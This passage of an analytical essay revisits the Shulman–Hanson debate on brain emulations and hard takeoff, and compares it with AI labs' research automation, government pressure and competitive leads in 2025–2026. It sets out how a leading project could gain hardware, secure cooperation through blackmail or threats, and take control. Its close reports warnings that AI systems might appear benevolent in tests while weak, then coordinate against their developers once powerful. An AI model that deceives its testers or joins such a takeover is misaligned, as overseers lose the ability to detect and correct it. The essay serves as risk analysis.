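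Even with r above 1, the explosion might take years. Chan and colleagues calculated that with an r of about 1.4, the average of three earlier estimates, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation. But they used a λ of 1.40, which means doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. With the same r and the λ of 0.6 that Davidson and Houlden use, the tenfold increase would take about three years.

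Davidson and Houlden added an immediate jump in speed when AI takes over the research (median eightfold) and a ceiling on how good software can get. They put the chance of fitting at least three years of AI progress into one year at about 60%, and the chance of fitting in at least ten at about 20%. They gave about a 10% chance to ten years of progress within four months, which is closer to what the 2008 debate meant by a hard takeoff. All these figures assume that AI has already fully automated AI research.

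### Experiments need computers too

Shulman's equation uses all the hardware to run the researchers. But AI researchers also need hardware for experiments, and copying a researcher does not create more chips. Whether this stops the loop depends on how far thinking can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, examined four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024. In their baseline model, labor and computing power substitute for each other easily, so extra researchers could keep progress going. When they allowed for experiments that must grow with the largest training runs, they found almost no substitution. In that case, a million more researchers would mostly wait for computer time. The data are not enough to determine which model is right.

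Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI raised a related problem with the estimates of r. Ho thinks the computing power needed to train a model of given ability falls about tenfold a year, much faster than the threefold that some estimates assumed, which would raise r. But some software improvements bring their full benefit only in large training runs. In one set of experiments, replacing an older type of network with a modern transformer, the design behind today's language models, made training 6 times as efficient at a small scale and 26 times as efficient with 30 times the computing power. Companies have been scaling up quickly, so some of the gains credited to research may come from hardware. Ho leans against a software explosion but does not rule it out.

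This objection is weaker against Shulman's original scenario. To test a change to emulation software, the project has to run an emulation, which takes about as much hardware as one researcher. A project with millions of emulated researchers could set aside a tenth of its hardware and run hundreds of thousands of tests at once. It also would not have to retrain anything, whereas Chan and colleagues note that a large AI training run can take three months or more. Leaving experiments out of the equation is therefore a much more serious omission for AI than for emulations, where it was a reasonable simplification.

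### How much AI research AI does now

The loop has started, at least in a weak form. According to Chan and colleagues, AI wrote a few percent of Anthropic's approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. Choosing what to do next is a better test of a researcher than writing code. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* described an internal experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude faced difficult points from real research sessions. It matched the human researcher's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

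The broadest measure so far is in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), which estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a general instruction while people supervised. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its records for July and sorted them into 378 categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how far AI had automated it. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work but did none of it entirely alone.

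Anthropic's own model produced these ratings of the company's work, and a share of tasks is different from a gain in speed. If the 26% took no time and everything else stayed the same, the whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic, in its August risk report, said AI had made its AI research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the research was going twice as fast. That gain could already fall within the 50% to 100% increase in productivity that Shulman gave in 2023 as the start of an explosion.

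## Whether the first project could take control

A project could speed up its research enormously and still end up as one rich company among several. To take control, it would also need enough hardware to run millions of copies of its emulations before rivals caught up, and the copies would have to stay united once they were powerful.

### Getting the hardware

*Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff* describes several ways the first project could get the hardware. A government that backs the project can give it a large fraction of the nation's server farms. A government that discovers a private project can seize the technology under national security laws and then do the same. Shulman thought it absurd to expect a firm to escape this, but one that did could sell its emulations' work online. Fast emulations could produce music, books and computer games, which the firm could sell through an existing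 company it had bought, without revealing who made them. Customers could not steal the software because it would never leave the firm's control, and the profits would pay for more research.

The last route is a secret deal. The project would anonymously approach a few dozen billionaires and chief executives who could supply computer time. It would prove its success by producing complex original text on a subject as soon as they asked. It could then secure their cooperation with promises, blackmail, threats or an appeal to its aims.

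Any chatbot can now pass that test, and AI companies never needed such secrecy. They announced what they were building, sold access to it and raised money from investors. Bloomberg Government's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth's Anthropic Threat* (2026) put Anthropic's value at $380 billion in February. By November the company was preparing to go public at a target valuation of $1.4 trillion, according to *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* (Porcaro, 2026). Shulman was therefore right that a project could get the hardware. He had concentrated on secret routes because he expected governments to seize any project they noticed.

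### Whether governments would allow it

Shulman expected governments to seize the technology because emulations would push wages below what humans need to live on and upset the military balance between nations. In the comments that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprinted, he wrote that governments would sooner let private citizens own nuclear missiles than knowingly leave such a technology uncontrolled in private hands. Hanson thought the comparison was wrong because nuclear weapons are useful only for war, while firms and nations would adopt emulations for the same reason they adopt any cheaper technology.

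So far governments have mostly behaved as Hanson expected, and private companies have developed AI in full view of them. The closest thing to Shulman's prediction in 2026 was a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which had a contract to use Anthropic's model Claude. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), defense officials later asked the company to permit "all lawful use", and it refused because this might include developing fully autonomous weapons or spying on the American public. In February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law meant to boost production for the Korean War, to make Anthropic drop its restrictions. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months, and Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain.

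Anthropic sued. By April, an appeals court in Washington had left the declaration in place during its review, while a California judge's order still blocked the wider ban (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*, 2026). In August a federal judge ruled for Anthropic, finding that the government had wanted to make an example of the company for criticizing it and had no articulable reason to believe that Anthropic would sabotage its model (MeriTalk). The narrower case in Washington was still pending (NPR, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). On 3 September a Pentagon official said that the company was still a designated risk (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*, 2026).

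Hegseth tried to compel a lab to change the terms on which the military used an existing product, whereas Shulman had imagined a state taking over the research itself. A government planning to do that would be very unlikely to have told its own agencies to stop using the technology.

Nationalizing AI companies has nevertheless become a political issue. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposed it in June, and Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) called for it in October. The US government already owns stakes in 40 companies, and Klaassen's *The Invisible Hand Wasn’t Meant to Be Held by the State* (2026) described these stakes as attempts to control the companies rather than rescue them. Porcaro pointed out that the Constitution allows the government to seize a company's shares if it pays just compensation,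 but in November was still discussing seizing Anthropic as a hypothetical.

Other proposals would leave the labs in private hands. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested placing outside evaluators in the labs and giving the government power to block risky training. Labs would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, which would directly slow the feedback loop.

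The lack of a seizure so far is only weak evidence against Shulman's prediction, which concerned a project that could replace its own researchers. No lab has fully automated its research, and governments might react very differently to one that no longer needed its human staff.

### Cheaper research for the leader

Hanson thought Shulman had made a basic economic mistake. He argued that selling emulations would make the project rich, but that anyone else with money could also invest in research. Yudkowsky answered that whoever had the cheapest emulations would get the cheapest research. Hanson told him to review the concept of opportunity cost, the income a firm gives up by using something itself instead of selling it.

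Suppose an emulated engineer costs $10 an hour to run and customers would pay $100. Each hour the engineer spends on the project's own research then costs the project $10 in running costs and $90 in lost profit, which adds up to the same $100 a rival would pay to rent the engineer. Hanson added that if firms gained much by supplying themselves at cost, they would form large cooperatives to do so, but that real conglomerates usually become more efficient after they are broken up.

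But this works only if the rival can rent the engineer. Shulman doubted that the leader would allow it, since selling the technology would expose the design to copying, and competition would then drive down its price. The project could hugely increase the value of its software by improving it before selling. Yudkowsky observed that many companies sell services while keeping their source code private. The opportunity cost does make the leader's research more expensive than its running costs suggest. Even so, if the leader turned rivals away, they could not hire its workers at any price.

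AI companies now sell access to most of their models, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using them to build competitors. The leading labs also have stronger models that they have not released. While only a lab's own staff can use a model, rivals cannot rent it, so Hanson's objection doesn't apply.

James Miller, the economist who also posted in the debate, made a different objection. If investors expected a lagging firm to be profitable in the long run, it could borrow as much as it needed, so the leader's larger income would give it no financial advantage. Shulman replied that lenders must be able to rely on contracts and property rights. If a borrower used the money for a successful intelligence explosion, no court could make it repay, and the lenders would have to trust its honor.

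Investors today have funded AI on a vast scale, which supports Miller's view. But a rival with enough money for computers would still lack the leader's design. Its human engineers would have to find that design while the leader had millions of copies of its emulations working on the next one. The rival's chances of catching up would therefore depend mostly on how fast the leader's knowledge spread.

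### Leaks and lead times

Hanson expected the technology to spread quickly. In his view, humans gained a vast lead over chimpanzees because innovations could not pass from one species to the other. People could copy farming and industrial methods from one another, so the first to use them gained far smaller leads. Shulman replied that companies commonly keep technical secrets for at least a few months, and that armies keep them much longer when the people involved support the cause. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, leaked to the Soviet Union because many nuclear scientists supported Communism, but it kept its secrets from Nazi Germany more successfully.

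In 2011 Shulman and Armstrong took the nuclear comparison further in a summary of a paper on AI arms races. The first five nuclear powers first tested bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, even though the Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and Britain had formally taken part in it. Shulman and Armstrong argued that a lead of only months could be decisive in an intelligence explosion. A leader whose research speeds up tenfold would make two and a half years of ordinary progress in three months. A rival a few months behind might then be several generations of technology behind, and the leader might be able to disarm it safely even if it had nuclear weapons.

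Current leads are about that long. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. Epoch AI estimated in October that downloadable models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. The gap to the labs' unreleased models is presumably larger, but outsiders cannot measure it.

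These figures fit Hanson's guess that the leader would be at most about a year ahead, and they are much shorter than the gaps between nuclear powers. But they come from a period when AI does only part of the research at any lab. Shulman's argument implies that the gap would widen once the leader automated the rest, so today's short leads protect rivals less than they seem to.

Selling AI has also turned out to be less safe than Shulman thought. He assumed that a firm could sell its emulations' work without risk if it kept the software to itself. But competitors can train a model on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation, without obtaining the stronger model. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that three US security agencies had accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot (the maker of Kimi), of doing this on an "industrial" scale. In a Reuters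 report from November, an unnamed US official said that Washington saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

The firm in Shulman's scenario would have revealed less to competitors than AI companies do. It would have sold novels and songs, which reveal little about how to do research and couldn't be used to reconstruct an emulated engineer's brain. AI companies earn money by answering customers' questions and doing technical work, and this output is the material a competitor needs for training. A lab can protect its best model by keeping it private, but then it gives up the revenue and needs investors to pay for its computers.

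### Copies of one trusted person

Even a project with a long lead might lose control of its own workforce, but Shulman thought emulation would solve this problem. The project would choose a few people with a common ideology and the right skills, then copy them until it had millions of workers who started with the same aims. They could buy hardware in several countries, lobby governments and make deals as a single group. Shulman called the result a cartel with "an utterly unprecedented combination of cohesion and scale".

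Hanson replied that twins fight and ideologues split into factions. He added that a firm that wanted profit would select people to copy mainly for sanity and earning power, and that such people were unlikely to be fanatically loyal. Shulman suggested that a chief executive could choose close friends or relatives instead. The project could test their copies' loyalty and regularly replace working copies with earlier saved versions, before experience changed their values.

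The next day, in "'Evicting' Brain Emulations", Shulman argued that Hanson's own market scenario, in which copying drives wages down until most emulations earn barely enough to rent the hardware they run on, required a similar degree of control. Shulman imagined a Google server farm with millions of copies of one programmer, Alice, all specialized in the same programming language. When a new language replaces it, copies of another programmer, Bob, can do the work more cheaply, and Google prepares to evict every Alice. If the Alices resist, perhaps together with other emulations who expect the same fate, they may take the owners' wealth. If they don't resist, someone must have found a way to make whole populations accept their own deletion. Shulman argued that a project could use the same methods to create a singleton.

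Hanson answered in "When Life Is Cheap, Death Is Cheap". People with ordinary personalities had accepted slavery, starvation and the killing of unproductive old people in many poor societies, most of which were not totalitarian. Owners could also use more modest methods to prevent revolts:

- They could build in hardware that tracks and disables a copy when its lease ends.
- They could offer retirement in a cheap, slow virtual world.
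- They could introduce new versions gradually and keep copies that would become obsolete together on separate hardware.
- They could train only minds that had never rebelled, even in simulated revolts.

Shulman agreed that these might work and thought they supported his point about control. Hanson replied that lenders already repossess cars and employers already check work histories, and that neither practice comes close to producing a world dictatorship. He asked for the model behind Shulman's prediction. Shulman said he had a detailed one but would need several posts to explain it.

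The dilemma is weaker than it appears. A copy only has to do nothing to accept eviction, whereas a takeover requires copies that control weapons and keep cooperating even when they could seize power for themselves. Some of Hanson's methods prevent revolts by making it harder for copies to act together, which would also weaken a cartel. But a project planning a takeover could use remote shutdown and simulated revolts on its own workers.

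*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman 2010) supplied part of the missing model. It described groups of related emulations whose members would sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. Such a group could save an emulation at its most productive moment, start a fresh copy for each short task and delete that copy afterwards. Shulman thought this might multiply output several times. Deleting copies after a short period would also keep their values from drifting apart, so a government could staff its army, police and bureaucracy with billions of copies with the same aims.

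Suppose a surprise attack would destroy an enemy completely, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's own population. Individuals who cared about their own survival would refuse to attack, but a superorganism could treat the loss as routine and replace the dead with new copies. Shulman also suggested that countries that distrusted each other could form joint inspection teams and regularly reset the inspectors to earlier versions, so that they could not carry secrets home. A singleton could then arise by treaty, without any one project conquering the rest.

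Hanson's main objection in *Shulman On Superorgs*, an undated response, is that shared values are expensive to maintain. Teams and firms usually have more loyalty than nations, and even people who want the same thing can coordinate badly. Copies that return to one saved version also lose what they have learned, and there may be no easy way to merge the skills of many specialists into one mind. Hanson thought that property rights, contracts and trade would bring most of the same benefits at lower cost. For example, an emulation could agree before its creation to end when it could no longer pay for its hardware. He concluded that Shulman had shown, at most, that organizations of emulations might be somewhat larger than human ones.

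Losing what emulations learn is a particular problem for a research project, which depends on workers who keep discovering things. Shulman's paper allows for saving new versions after an emulation has studied something, but the project would have to test each new version's loyalty. The faster its researchers learned, the more testing it would need.

AI models fit one part of Shulman's plan better than emulations do. All copies of a model start with the same trained values, and these normally stay fixed while the copies work. A developer can test one version, run a million copies of it and stop them after an hour, without first finding a person who would agree to live that way.

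An emulation would inherit the loyalties of someone the project had known for years, but an AI's aims come from its training, and its developers have to infer them from its behavior. Shulman and Armstrong warned in 2011 that many AI systems could appear benevolent in safety tests while they were weak, then cause great harm once they had more power. If a model had aims that testing didn't reveal, all its copies would probably share them. The copies might then work together against the lab that built them, as closely as Shulman expected emulations to cooperate.
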